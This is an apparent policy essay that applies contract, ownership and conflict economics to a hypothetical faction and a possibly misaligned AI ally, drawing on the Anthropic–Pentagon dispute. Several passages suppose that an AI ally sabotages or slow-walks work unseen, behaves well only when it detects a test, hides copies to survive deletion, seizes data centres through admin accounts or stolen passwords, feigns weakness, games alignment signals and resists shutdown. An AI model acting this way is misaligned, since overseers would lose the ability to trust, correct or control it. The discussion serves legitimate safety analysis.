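The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version on tasks like those it is intended for, and decides when to install a new one. Katsas and Rao thought the possibility of a secret change was enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that they relied on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. They also cited the company's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and cases where the model had refused government users' requests.

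Lin described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody there accused the company of malice. The incident does little to support a claim of sabotage, but it is good evidence that a developer's choices remain in a model after delivery. A model can refuse a request even when its developer has no access to the model and does not know about the request.

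Although the courts reached different results, both accepted that Anthropic could not intervene in a running copy of its model, and neither doubted that Anthropic's training shaped what the copy would do. They disagreed about whether that influence amounts to a security risk. For a military user, the risk depends on how well testing reveals what training has put into the model. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, but it is hard to prove that a test would miss something nobody has found.

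The lack of a remote switch also reduces what a developer can gain from a hold-up. Suppose the installed model is worth 100 to the Pentagon, the next version would be worth 130, and the best substitute is worth 50. If the developer could switch off the installed model, the Pentagon would be left with the substitute, and 130 − 50 = 80 would be at stake in the talks. If the developer can only withhold the next version, the Pentagon keeps the installed model, and 130 − 100 = 30 is at stake. This protection shrinks as the installed model ages, because an enemy may have something newer. It also depends on the Pentagon being legally allowed to keep using its copy after a break, or doing so anyway.

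In terms of effective control, the Pentagon held most of the residual rights throughout. It decided who used Claude, on which networks and for which tasks, and Anthropic would probably not have known if someone had broken the policy. The company kept its contractual right to forbid two uses, its influence through training and its control of future versions. The Pentagon could have ignored the policy in secret, but a breach that became known could have led to a lawsuit and the loss of the next model. The Pentagon fought hard to remove a restriction Anthropic could not enforce, which suggests that legal title matters even to a party with control. Officers and contractors are reluctant to base plans on a use their contract forbids.

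Neither side got the contract it wanted. The Pentagon now uses other models, and Anthropic has kept its restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a broader ban than the one Lin found in the negotiations. Anthropic had gone public the day before, at a valuation the interviewer put at almost $2 trillion. The company's fallback was evidently strong enough for it to survive losing the Pentagon. It is less clear whether it could have survived Hegseth's original order, which Lin had blocked within a month.

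### The federal contract clause

The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, addressed the same question in a draft clause for AI contracts. Under the March 2026 draft, suppliers would grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose, and the government would own models customised for it. The agency revised the text in June.

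Under an irrevocable licence, a supplier cannot legally withdraw a system from the licensed customer during a dispute, though it can still exclude others. The practical effect depends on where the model runs. On the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic already had no way to shut a model down. A civilian agency that reaches a model over the internet depends on servers that the supplier or a cloud company operates, and a licence does not keep those servers running. If the supplier cut off access, the agency would have a good claim in court, but that might be little help to an office that needs the system the same day.

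Government ownership of customised models would reverse the pattern McCabe found in commercial contracts, where the supplier keeps every improvement made with the customer's data. The licence and the ownership term also depend on each other. Owning a customised model that is only an add-on to the original weights would be worth little if the supplier could withdraw those weights. With both terms, the government would own the add-on and have a permanent right to use the original weights. This would achieve some of what Hart and Moore recommend for assets that are useless apart, without the government buying the developer.

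Giving the buyer control weakens the supplier's incentive to invest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer can spend 30 adapting a model for a tax office, and the result is worth 80 to that office and 40 in sales to other governments. If the developer owns the adapted model, it can earn the 40 without the tax office's consent and expects to get half of the 80 by bargaining, for a total of 80. If the tax office owns the model and can run it without the developer, they bargain only over the 40 from other sales, and the developer expects 20. It would then do the work only if the office paid a fee of at least 10. A fee works for tasks the office can specify and check, but it is harder to buy careful work this way when nobody can measure it.

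Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon had published a coherent strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI, then made it conflicted by resorting to threats and punishment. A standard clause has an advantage over that approach because suppliers see it before they invest. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline to bid, and one that accepts them has priced in the loss of control. The hold-up problem is worst when a customer asks for the same rights midway through a contract.

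### A developer is not an AI ally

Claude took no part in these negotiations. The restrictions were Anthropic's, the emails were between Michael and Amodei, and the money at stake was the company's. This limits the comparison with an AI ally where it would be most useful. Lin could find that the developer had no power over a deployed model because the two were separate. An AI ally would be present in every running copy, and could refuse a task or do it badly at the moment of use without sending a signal to anyone outside the building. The evidence that settled Michael's fear of a remote switch would therefore not reassure a faction worried about its AI ally.

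The Pentagon's testing would also offer less protection, because an ally might behave well only when it detected a test.

The dispute took place during a conflict with Iran, so it is not evidence of what happens once an enemy is gone. The D.C. Circuit cited the fighting as a reason to leave the choice of supplier to the Pentagon, and that reason would weaken in peacetime. But the Pentagon broke with its only classified AI supplier while it still needed Claude for operations. It could do this because competitors were willing to replace Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. The faction in the wartime scenario has no such competitor.

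## Control rights without a court

Anthropic could ask two courts to rule on the Pentagon's measures against it. A misaligned AI ally that fell out with a victorious faction would have nowhere to appeal, and the faction might have no court whose orders the ally would follow. The theory of ownership assumes that such courts exist. Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control", but their definition excludes rights taken by force. When they asked the jurist Richard Posner how lawyers define ownership, he referred them to an 1881 passage by Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes thought an owner's rights were much the same as a possessor's, with the law "more or less" protecting the owner's power to keep others out. After a war, it may be unclear who provides that protection.

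Suppose the faction has promised its ally a tenth of a data centre's running time. After the victory the faction appoints the judges and its soldiers guard the building, so in practice it decides whether its own promise binds it. If the ally runs the scheduling software, it can ignore the law too and keep using chips that the government has assigned to the treasury until engineers take the software away from it.

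Herschel Grossman (not the Grossman of the ownership model) starts from this kind of situation in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*. He defines an effective property right as control over the use of a resource and what it produces, and argues that a state is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. He thinks that even in a modern country with police and courts, people protect their property mostly by locking their doors.

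### What stands behind a human contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a worker who each earn a reward for every box they carry across a room. Someone then puts a vase in the way. The robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. The worker walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that others would think less of her, and that she would feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply the missing term, and both sides sign an incomplete contract more readily because they expect a neutral process to fill the gaps.

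A faction and its ally would have few of these supports. Nobody can fine a system that owns nothing, and an ally with one possible partner has little use for a good reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that outside penalties are hard to apply to AI. They hope engineers can build systems that predict which actions a community would punish and count those actions as losses, as people do when they feel guilt. But a misaligned ally might predict disapproval accurately and use the prediction only to avoid getting caught. It would also be unclear which community's norms the system should learn after a civil war. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that norms depend on context, so breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies and terrible if the vase is sacred.

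The faction's promises also become harder to enforce. A government that has just won a war may answer to no stronger party, and its own citizens may not care whether it keeps its word to a machine.

### A contest over assets worth 100

Some economists have studied bargaining without any such supports. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer contrasts two ways of making a living: producing goods for exchange and taking what others have produced. He counts lawsuits and strikes, as well as wars, as forms of taking, and he argues that people reach every settlement under the threat of conflict. This work does not concern AI allies, but it allows for a partner who would ignore legal title.

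Suppose the data centres, weights and archives are worth 100 together, and that neither the faction nor the ally recognises the other's claim. Each spends resources on gaining control, and its chance of ending up with everything equals its share of the total spending. The faction might pay for guards and for engineers who audit the ally's code, while the ally might use computing time to look for weak passwords. Both lose what they spend, whoever wins. If the faction spends x and the ally spends y, the faction expects

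100x/(x + y) − x

Two allies compete for assets worth 100. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). The first does best where one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which means that 100y/(x + y)² = 1. The same condition holds for the second with x and y exchanged, so each spends 25. Each then has an even chance of winning 100 and an expected net gain of 25. Their combined spending of 50 uses up half the value of the assets.

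Both would be better off spending nothing and taking 50 each. But if the ally spent nothing, the faction could win everything by spending almost nothing, and the ally knows this. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, use this contest to explain why unarmed peace needs an agreement that someone can enforce. They show that the waste depends on how strongly extra spending raises the odds. If the odds depended on the square root of each side's spending, each would spend 12.5 instead of 25.

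If both sides respected a title to the assets, the faction could own them and neither side would spend anything on seizing or defending them. The loss in Grossman and Hart's model comes from useful investments that nobody makes. In the earlier example of the tax officers and the demobilisation plan, control by the faction still left the two sides 40 of a possible gain of 70. The contest destroys half the value of assets that already exist, and partners who expect it will probably also invest less beforehand.

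In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the two sides arm and then negotiate to avoid a fight that would destroy part of the prize. The loss from arming depends on how they divide the prize. The table applies the paper's division rules to the prize of 100. Where the table includes destruction, a fight would destroy 40.

| Arrangement | Each side spends | Each side expects | Left after spending and damage |
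|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable agreement to share equally | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Settlement in proportion to fighting strength | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Settlement that shares equally what peace saves | 15 | 35 | 70 |
| Fight that destroys nothing | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Fight that destroys 40 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Sharing the savings equally reduces arming because each side's weapons then affect only the 60 that would survive a fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas infer that norms against threats can leave both sides better off even when no authority enforces them.

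Greater productivity does not bring greater power in these models. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources. The ally can turn a unit into 4 units of output and the faction can turn one into 1, but a unit gives either side the same fighting strength. The ally gives up more output for each unit it uses to fight, so it uses about 42 units and the faction uses 83. Together they produce 250 units of output instead of a possible 500, and the ally has a one-in-three chance of winning all of it. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, had already found this inverse relation between productivity and power, and also that two parties without property rights may cooperate while one dominates the other. But if each of the ally's units in the example above also gave it four times the fighting strength, the ally would have about a 55% chance of winning,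 even though the faction would use all 100 of its units to fight.

### When fighting looks better than settling

Destruction gives both sides a reason to settle, but a fight can also remove an opponent for good. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period version, a settlement leaves both sides in place, and they must arm again later. Suppose the assets yield 100 now and 100 later, and a fight now would destroy 10% of both. An even chance at 180 is worth 90 to each side. A settlement gives each side 50 now and 50 later, less 22.5 for arming in the second period (a quarter of the 90 that would survive a fight then), or 77.5 in total. Both would rather fight, even with complete information about each other. On these assumptions, fighting is better whenever it leaves more than 80% of the assets intact.

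An artillery battle over a data centre would probably destroy far more than that. A seizure through an administrator account might damage nothing, so this reasoning applies most to the quietest form of takeover. The reasoning also holds only if the loser disappears, but a hidden copy of the ally could survive the deletion of its files.

An uneven balance of power adds another danger, because the stronger side may gain more from fighting than from negotiating. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) models rivals who first build capacity and then either negotiate or spend more resources on a fight. Suppose they compete for a prize of 100 and equal effort gives the stronger side four-to-one odds. In one version of the model, where capacity enters as its square root, negotiation leaves the stronger side with 72 after costs and the weaker side with 12.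 If both expect a fight, the stronger side gets 83 and the weaker side almost nothing. The weaker side spends 8 on capacity when it expects to negotiate, because this improves its share, but only about 0.3 when it expects to lose a fight, so the stronger side can win with little spending. With equal strength, each side gets 37.5 by negotiating and 12.5 by fighting.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) found that unequal strength made conflict more likely when the players chose their own demands, but not when they received a proposed division from outside. Schaller and Skaperdas mention another experiment in which greater inequality did not lead to more fighting. Neither experiment tests Schaller and Skaperdas's mechanism.

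Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) argues that a balance without a ruler can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each party keeps enough income to survive. Computer security may not meet the first condition, because a single stolen password can open a whole network. The ally might not meet the second, because it needs a minimum amount of compute to operate.

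### Hidden aims and abilities

Talks always succeed in Grossman and Hart's model because the managers know the same facts. But the faction does not know its ally's aims and may not know the ally's abilities.

Suppose the faction can make its ally one offer for sharing assets worth 100, and a fight would leave the winner with assets worth 80. A weak ally would have a 10% chance of winning, so it would accept 8. A strong ally would have a 60% chance and would refuse anything below 48. The faction thinks there is a 25% chance that its ally is strong. If it offers 48, either type accepts and the faction keeps 52. If it offers 8, it keeps 92 if the ally is weak and expects 32 from a fight if the ally is strong, for an average of 77. The faction therefore makes the low offer, despite a 25% chance of a fight that would destroy a fifth of the assets' value. The high offer is better only if the chance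 that the ally is strong exceeds two-thirds.

The ally cannot solve the problem by announcing that it is strong, because a weak ally would make the same claim. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe this as a standard explanation of war, in which rivals exaggerate their strength and cannot believe each other. A strong AI ally planning a seizure may instead prefer to look weak, because the faction might reduce its access if it learned how capable the ally was.

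Aims are harder to observe than strength. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system that expects humans to rewrite its goals may withhold information to keep its current ones. They suggest that willingness to ask for help might indicate good alignment, because a system loses more from being corrected the further its aims are from the human's. But they note that a system could exploit this by asking often about matters on which it already agrees with the human and acting alone on the rest. For example, an ally might consult the faction about every train timetable but not about who holds the passwords.

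### Control as the prize

The ownership models assume that the parties can trade all benefits against each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people cannot fully trade some things they value, such as fair treatment or caring for their own children. A state's power to switch off its ally may be one of these. If so, and if the ally wants above all that nobody be able to switch it off, no amount of computing time will win its consent, and the two cannot reach a deal.

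If an asset cannot be split, the parties can draw lots for it. In the contest, a risk-neutral party is indifferent between half the prize and an even chance of all of it. No sensible government would leave control of its own networks to chance, but the ally might accept such a gamble if it valued each extra chip as much as the last. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that risk aversion favours settlement, so a risk-neutral ally would have less reason to settle than the government.

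In practice, control comes in degrees. The faction could let the ally run the railways but not the army, and could promise not to delete the ally while keeping the right to pause it. An ally that wants compute for some further purpose might also accept payment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that people may have to "buy out" an advanced system before it will accept a change to its goals, much as a firm pays a partner to give up an old contract. They add that designers should plan for this because the system's original goals determine the price.

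### Investment that arms the investor

In Grossman and Hart's theory, the danger is that partners will invest too little. The rivals in Schaller and Skaperdas's model also make investments that no contract can cover, but they use them to improve their odds in a fight. A single investment by the ally could be both productive and useful in a fight. Preparing the demobilisation plan, for example, would teach the ally how to reopen the ports and which officers command which arms depots.

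The faction expected to gain 40 from that plan. If it values its victory at 300 and faced no risk of seizure before, the plan is worth having only if it raises the ally's chance of a successful seizure by less than about 12 percentage points. Above that, hold-up benefits the faction by discouraging the ally from preparing the plan. The faction's own investments need checking in a similar way. Training officers to work only through the ally raises output but weakens the faction's position in a fight, while keeping a few clerks who can run the payroll by hand does the reverse.

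Close supervision can also reduce an agent's effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to explain that an agent learns less when it expects a well-informed superior to overrule it. A superior can therefore encourage effort by staying ignorant, since this commits her not to interfere. This is good advice for a manager whose subordinate broadly shares her aims, but a faction that followed it with a misaligned ally would give up the knowledge it needs to notice a seizure.

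### A smaller surplus or a safer one

A faction has no reason to judge ownership by the total surplus it produces, as economists usually do. By that standard, if the ally took the faction's assets without damaging them, the seizure would be only a transfer, because the ally's gain would offset the faction's loss.

Suppose close integration with the ally would produce a peacetime surplus of 180, of which the faction would get 90, with a 10% chance that the ally seizes everything. A looser arrangement would produce 100, of which the faction would get 50, with a 1% chance of seizure. If the faction values what it already holds at V, it should compare 0.9(V + 90) with 0.99(V + 50). Close integration is better when V is below 350, and the looser arrangement is better when V is above 350. At a V of 1,000, for example, close integration is worth 981 and the looser arrangement 1,039.5. A faction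 with a great deal to lose should therefore accept a smaller surplus to reduce the risk of losing control. A government that has just won a war for its survival is usually in this position. A mistake about the surplus is also easier to correct later than a loss of control.

The faction should still share some of the surplus with its ally. If the ally could seize assets worth 400 with a 10% chance of success, an attempt would be worth 40 to it, ignoring any punishment for failure. An allowance worth more than 40 would remove the motive to try. Providing the allowance as computing time is risky because the extra time might raise the ally's chance of success. If that chance rose to 15%, the allowance would have to exceed 60. The faction should therefore give up benefits more readily than control, and choose benefits that the ally cannot easily turn into fighting strength.

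An arrangement that suits the faction may still be bad for other people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the economists' test of efficiency gives little weight to people who start with little, and that no measure based only on each person's own satisfaction can settle which values a society should pursue. The defeated population starts with very little. A ruling group that keeps sole command of a very capable AI might be safe from the AI, while its subjects have less protection from the group.

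### What ownership still predicts

Ownership analysis remains useful without a court, because much of it concerns who can refuse what. In Grossman and Hart's example, a printer gets more money if he owns the press, because he can refuse to print extra copies if negotiations fail. A utility that can cut the power, a faction that can withhold fresh radar data and an ally that can withhold its best work have the same kind of leverage, however a judge would rule.

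The bargaining formula also works when the fallback is a fight. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, each receives what it could expect from fighting plus half of those savings. Suppose the faction would win 70% of the time and a fight would reduce what they are dividing from 100 to 60. The faction could expect 42 from fighting and the ally 18. Peace saves 40, so they settle on 62 and 38. The managers in Grossman and Hart's model divide their gains the same way, but their fallback depends on who owns the assets.

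Legal title can affect who would win. In Herschel Grossman's model, two parties defend their own claims and attack each other's, and the share each keeps depends on how effective attack is compared with defence. If an attacker's effort counts half as much as a defender's, each keeps two-thirds of its claim. If law or custom reduces the attacker's effectiveness to a quarter of the defender's, each keeps four-fifths. Attack can become pointless if institutions are strong enough, if attacking has a large fixed cost, if the parties deal with each other repeatedly, or if one side builds its defences before the other decides whether to attack.

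Without a court, legal title would work mainly by influencing people. Guards decide whose orders to obey and engineers whose password resets to carry out, and most of them will probably follow the party they regard as the lawful owner. This would seriously hinder an ally that controls the software but needs humans to replace failed chips. The Pentagon's fight over a restriction that Anthropic could not enforce also suggests that legal terms influence people. Title would offer less protection as machines took over the guarding and repairs.

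## Contracts and ownership arrangements against hold-up

Respect for legal title may deter people from seizing existing assets. During the war, the faction and its AI ally also need a reason to create new assets, even though each can foresee that the other may exploit it afterwards. Economists have proposed several arrangements that provide such a reason, most of them designed for companies that can go to court. Each arrangement depends on something that a victor and its ally may lack.

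### A default for the talks after victory

Partners who cannot rule out renegotiation can still agree in advance on how it will work. In *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994) showed that a contract can typically produce efficient investment by setting a default that applies if talks break down and giving one side all the bargaining power in those talks. This holds even if no court can verify what either side invested.

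*Module 12* of Georgiadis's lecture notes derives a simple version for a buyer and a seller. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the faction is the buyer and the ally is the seller. The ally may run the faction's railways after the war, which costs it 40 if its preparations succeed and 120 if they fail. The service is worth 100 to the faction if the faction's own preparations succeed and 20 if they fail. It is therefore worth providing only if both succeed, for a gain of 60. Each side chooses its chance of success, and a chance of i costs 25i³, so a 40% chance costs 1.6 and an 80% chance 12.8.

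If the two sides split the gain equally after the war, each expects 30 from a joint success and aims for only a 40% chance of succeeding at its own part. Their joint gain is then 0.16 × 60 minus costs of 3.2, or 6.4. If each aimed for 80%, the joint gain would be 12.8.

Suppose there is also a default under which the ally runs 60% of the lines for a fixed price unless the two sides agree otherwise. After the war, the faction makes one final offer, which gives the ally what it would get from the default. Successful preparation cuts the ally's cost under the default by 0.6 × 80, or 48, which is enough to make the ally aim for 80%. The faction keeps everything above the ally's default payoff, so it receives the full benefit of its own success and also aims for 80%. The ally never actually runs 60% of the lines, because full service or none is always better, but the default still determines how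 much each side invests.

The faction's single final offer is hard to arrange, since the ally could always reply with a counteroffer. Aghion and colleagues show that a penalty for delay can have the same effect. One side deposits a sum and gets it back without interest once the two settle. If only the ally has made a deposit, only the ally loses by waiting, so it gives way.

Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, found that a simpler contract is enough if a court can verify delivery. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the contract sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. In the railway example, the ally could receive 88 more for running the trains than for leaving them alone. If its preparations succeed, it can earn 88 − 40 = 48 by running them. If they fail, running the trains would lose money, so it does not run them. Success is again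 worth 48 to the ally. If only the faction's preparations have failed, the faction pays the ally 48 not to provide a service it hardly needs. The faction gains 12 when both succeed and loses 48 when only the ally does, so it receives the full value of its own success, 60. The ally gets most of the benefit from this option, so it would have to compensate the faction in advance, perhaps with unpaid work during the war.

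These results assume that the partners know at the start which service they will want to trade, that they can see each other's costs, and that somebody will enforce the default. A court can check whether a truckload of coal arrived more easily than it can decide whether an ally whose trains ran twenty minutes late all winter had delivered a railway service, and a victorious faction and its ally may have no court at all. The partners could reduce the risk by exchanging small amounts, such as a day of trains for a day of computing time, so that neither could cheat the other out of more than a day's worth. But the faction could still offer half as much computing time for the same trains the next day, so small exchanges would not prevent hold-up.

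### Investments that benefit the other side

In the railway example, each side's preparations benefit itself, but much of what an ally could prepare for the peace would benefit mainly the faction. A better demobilisation plan, for example, is worth more to the faction but does not make the ally's own work cheaper. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) calls these cooperative investments and finds that if the partners cannot commit never to renegotiate, a contract has no value for such investments, and the partners may as well leave everything to later bargaining.

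In the railway example, suppose the ally's preparations raise the value of the service to the faction and leave the ally's cost at 40. Under the option contract, the ally receives 88 − 40 = 48 whether or not it prepares, so it has no reason to prepare. Ordinary bargaining would at least give it half of the added value. A promise not to renegotiate would help, but after the victory nobody could stop the two sides from renegotiating.

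Standard theory predicts that contracts are useless when an investment directly benefits the party who did not make it and the parties may renegotiate. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. Option contracts nevertheless led to significantly more investment than no contract.

One possible explanation is Hart and Moore's later theory that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. In a related experiment, sellers renegotiating a contract asked for markups 45% lower on average than sellers with no contract, although both groups were in the same strategic position. Buyers were more likely to reject a given markup if they had a contract. If this explanation is right, a wartime agreement might restrain the faction's officials even though nobody could enforce it. The experiments tested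 people, so they are weak evidence that an agreement would restrain the ally.

Some investments benefit both sides because they improve an asset the investor might later acquire. Edlin and Hermalin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, note that an agent who improves an asset may come to value it more, which strengthens the agent's position in later talks. If this effect outweighs the fear of hold-up, an option contract produces efficient investment. Otherwise, the partners need an outside signal of how much the agent invested. When the signal is unreliable, the best contract may include penalties so harsh that a court would refuse to enforce them. A victorious faction could impose such penalties without a court, but its ally would then have to trust it not to invent failures.

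### Hostages

In a 1983 article, Williamson compared business pledges with the hostages that rulers once gave each other to secure treaties. For example, a supplier spends 50 on a plant for one buyer, each order costs 30 to produce, and the agreed price is 80. Demand then falls, and the order is worth only 60 to the buyer. The two should still trade, because the order is worth more than the 30 it costs to produce, but the buyer would rather cancel than lose 20. If the buyer would forfeit a pledge worth 50 by cancelling, it goes ahead with the order. With the pledge, it cancels only if the order is worth less than 30, which is when cancelling is efficient.

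A pledge gives the supplier holding it a reason to provoke a cancellation and keep the pledge. Williamson proposed pledging something that the giver treasures but the holder has little use for. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one as the hostage. Partners can also make themselves vulnerable to each other by trading in both directions, and Williamson interpreted some exchanges of petrol between Canadian oil companies this way.

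Pledges could correct the imbalances that victory creates. After the war, the ally gained ½(60 + L − M), where L is what the faction would lose from a break and M is what the ally would lose. With L at 150 and M at 0, the ally gained 105. If it had pledged an asset worth 150 to itself and nothing to the faction, M would also have been 150 and the ally would have gained only 30. A pledge by the faction could likewise protect the ally. With L at 0 and M at 100, the ally had to give back 20 of its wartime payment, but if the faction had made a similar pledge worth 100 to itself, the ally would have gained 30.

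It is hard to say what an AI ally could pledge. It might give the faction disks holding one of its long-running projects, but the faction would have to know how much the ally valued the project and whether it had kept another copy. A misaligned ally might exaggerate how much it cared about something it could easily spare. The faction has better things to pledge, such as gold or chips in a neutral country, but it would need a neutral party to hold them. If it gave its ally direct control of something vital, such as the power grid, the ally could use it against the faction in a fight.

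### Custody of the weights

Software customers sometimes require a supplier to deposit its source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the supplier goes out of business. A neutral custodian could hold an AI ally's weights on similar terms.

Custody of the weights could restore the ally's reason to invest. When the faction could run its own copy and get 60 of the demobilisation plan's value of 80 without the ally, the ally received only 10, so it would not prepare a plan that cost it 30. If the custodian prevented the faction from using a copy to replace a cooperating ally, the ally would again receive 40 and would prepare the plan. To protect the faction, the custodian could release a copy if the ally stopped work.

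The custodian would have to decide whose fault a breakdown was. If any breakdown led to the release of a copy, the faction could refuse every reasonable offer, collect the weights and get its 60. If the custodian released nothing without proof of bad faith, the ally could work slowly and blame the data. Yet the partners were looking for a custodian partly because they had no judge to settle such disputes.

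A custodian that could choose when to release the weights would also have bargaining power, like the skipper who owned the yacht in Hart and Moore's example. If the three parties split the plan's value of 80 equally, the ally would receive about 27 and would not spend 30 on the plan. The custodian should therefore follow fixed rules for a fixed fee, although those rules would also fail to cover every situation.

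Custody also works only if no other copies exist, and the faction's engineers or the ally itself might copy the weights from a working data centre. The custodian could prevent this by running the data centre too, but the faction's air defence would then depend on an outsider. A small neutral state might not resist pressure from the victor, and a powerful state acting as custodian would gain access to a very capable and possibly misaligned system.

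### A single owner

If the faction owned the weights, the compute and the data, it would not need a custodian. Hart explains why such ownership protects the owner's investments but weakens everyone else's. As a partial remedy, he says the owner can pay in advance for an investment that a contract can describe. In the earlier example, the plan cost the ally 50 and gave each side 40, so any fee between 10 and 40 would make both better off. But if the faction paid first, the ally could deliver a careless plan, and if the faction paid last, it could find fault with a good one.

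A contract can also transfer control when a measurable condition is met. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which an investor wants profit and a manager also values running the company in her own way. The manager has no money to buy the investor's consent, so later bargaining cannot correct every bad decision, and it matters who is in control. Under some assumptions, the manager should have control when the company is doing well and the investor when it is doing badly. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found this pattern in venture capital contracts, which often gave the investor full control if the company did poorly and returned most of it to the founder if the company did very well.

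An agreement with the ally could follow this pattern. The ally might schedule the railways as long as 30 trains a night arrived on time, and the faction's officers would take over if the number fell below 20. This works only if the ally can't falsify the count and the officers still know how to run a railway. The rule protects the faction only against poor work, because an ally planning to seize power could keep the trains on time until it did. Venture capitalists can safely reward success with more control because a successful founder can't use the company to take over the investors' other assets.

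### The Defense Plant Corporation

The United States used state ownership on a very large scale in the Second World War to make companies willing to expand. Early in the war, a manufacturer that built its own bomber factory would have had one customer, whose demand would end with the fighting. The factory would have been what Williamson calls a dedicated asset, and it might have been almost worthless in peacetime.

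The government took over that risk. Charles Henderson, the chairman of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, explains in *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* that a 1940 law allowed the lender to create companies that could buy land, build and equip arms factories, and lease them to private firms. It set up the Defense Plant Corporation that August. According to American Affairs, the Defense Plant Corporation financed the factories and kept title to them, while private firms ran them and had the option to buy them after the war. The state bore the risk that the buildings and machines would lose their value, and the firms bore the risk of running them badly. A firm that had not invested in the factory could not lose money on it if the orders stopped.

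The option also gave the operator a reason to improve a plant it did not own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has a 30% chance of being worth 90 in peacetime and will otherwise be worth very little, and that the operator has an option to buy it at 50. An improvement that costs 5 would raise the 90 to 110, so the operator expects to gain 0.3 × 20 = 6 and makes the improvement. Without the option, it might have to split the 20 with the government. It would then expect to gain only 3 and would not make the improvement.

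Between 1940 and 1945 the Defense Plant Corporation spent more than $9 billion on 2,300 projects in 46 states and overseas, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*. At the end of the war it owned an estimated 10–12% of the country's industrial capacity, according to SNAC's archival record *Defense Plant Corporation*.

Selling the plants took longer than building them. The corporation's counsel, Klagsbrunn, told a Senate committee during the war that it could not mark any plant for sale because the military might need it again the next day. Time reported that several plants declared surplus a month earlier were already returning to war production. Delay could lower a plant's price, because workers left when its future was uncertain. The corporation was therefore negotiating conditional sales or leases for more than 70 plants.

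Officials also disagreed about the price. Some wanted to sell quickly to the highest bidder, while others wanted the sales to serve wider social aims. Attorney General Francis Biddle proposed basing the price on a plant's peacetime value rather than its cost. Time reported that under his plan for some $16 billion of government war plants, companies would lease the plants for three to five years and then buy them at a price based on the profits they had made.

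By the end of September 1947, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had sold former Defense Plant Corporation property valued at about $0.5 billion, some of it to operators that exercised their options to buy it. It had transferred another $4.6 billion worth of industrial property, nearly all of it also from the Defense Plant Corporation, to the War Assets Administration, which disposed of surplus goods. That agency had sold $1.6 billion worth, including $350 million on terms that let the government take the property back. Two years after the war, the government had sold about two-fifths of this property by value.

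A faction could copy the main idea by paying for wartime data centres itself and letting its ally run them. State ownership removed a danger for the American operators because they had businesses of their own to return to. An AI ally would have nowhere else to run, so the faction's ownership would expose it to hold-up more than anything else. An option on computing time might reassure the ally, if a trustee could hold it. The American government could also count on getting its plants back after years of private operation, because courts and police supported its title and no operator wanted to replace the government. A faction could not assume either condition with a misaligned ally. The term most worth copying is the government's right to take back plants it had sold, which let it give up ownership and still have the plants in an emergency.

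### Contract and property rights for AI

Several of these remedies fail because an AI can't own anything, so it can't pay in advance, make a deposit or hold an option. In their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They base their argument on human safety rather than the welfare of AI.

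Salib and Goldstein begin with a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and a misaligned AI would both do better in peace than in a destructive conflict, but each is better off striking whatever the other does, because striking removes a rival. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one the law gives some animals, would change little. Contract and property rights would let the two sides make many small trades over a long period, so each would lose future gains by attacking. They compare this with the way trade tends to keep peace between countries.

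The argument depends on how long both sides expect the trade to last. Suppose the ally gains 10 a year from trade and values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. The stream of gains is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, so the ally would not give it up for a seizure worth 150. If the ally thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the faction will end the arrangement, the stream is worth only about 69, and the seizure is the better choice. A law that the faction can easily change would do little to reduce that 10%.

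The proposal also assumes that the AI continues to gain from trading with people. Even if it does, an ally strong enough to take the faction's land and power stations easily might gain more by taking them. Economists usually defend the assumption with comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can do the work for which it gives up the least other output. But this shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than taking the other party's resources.

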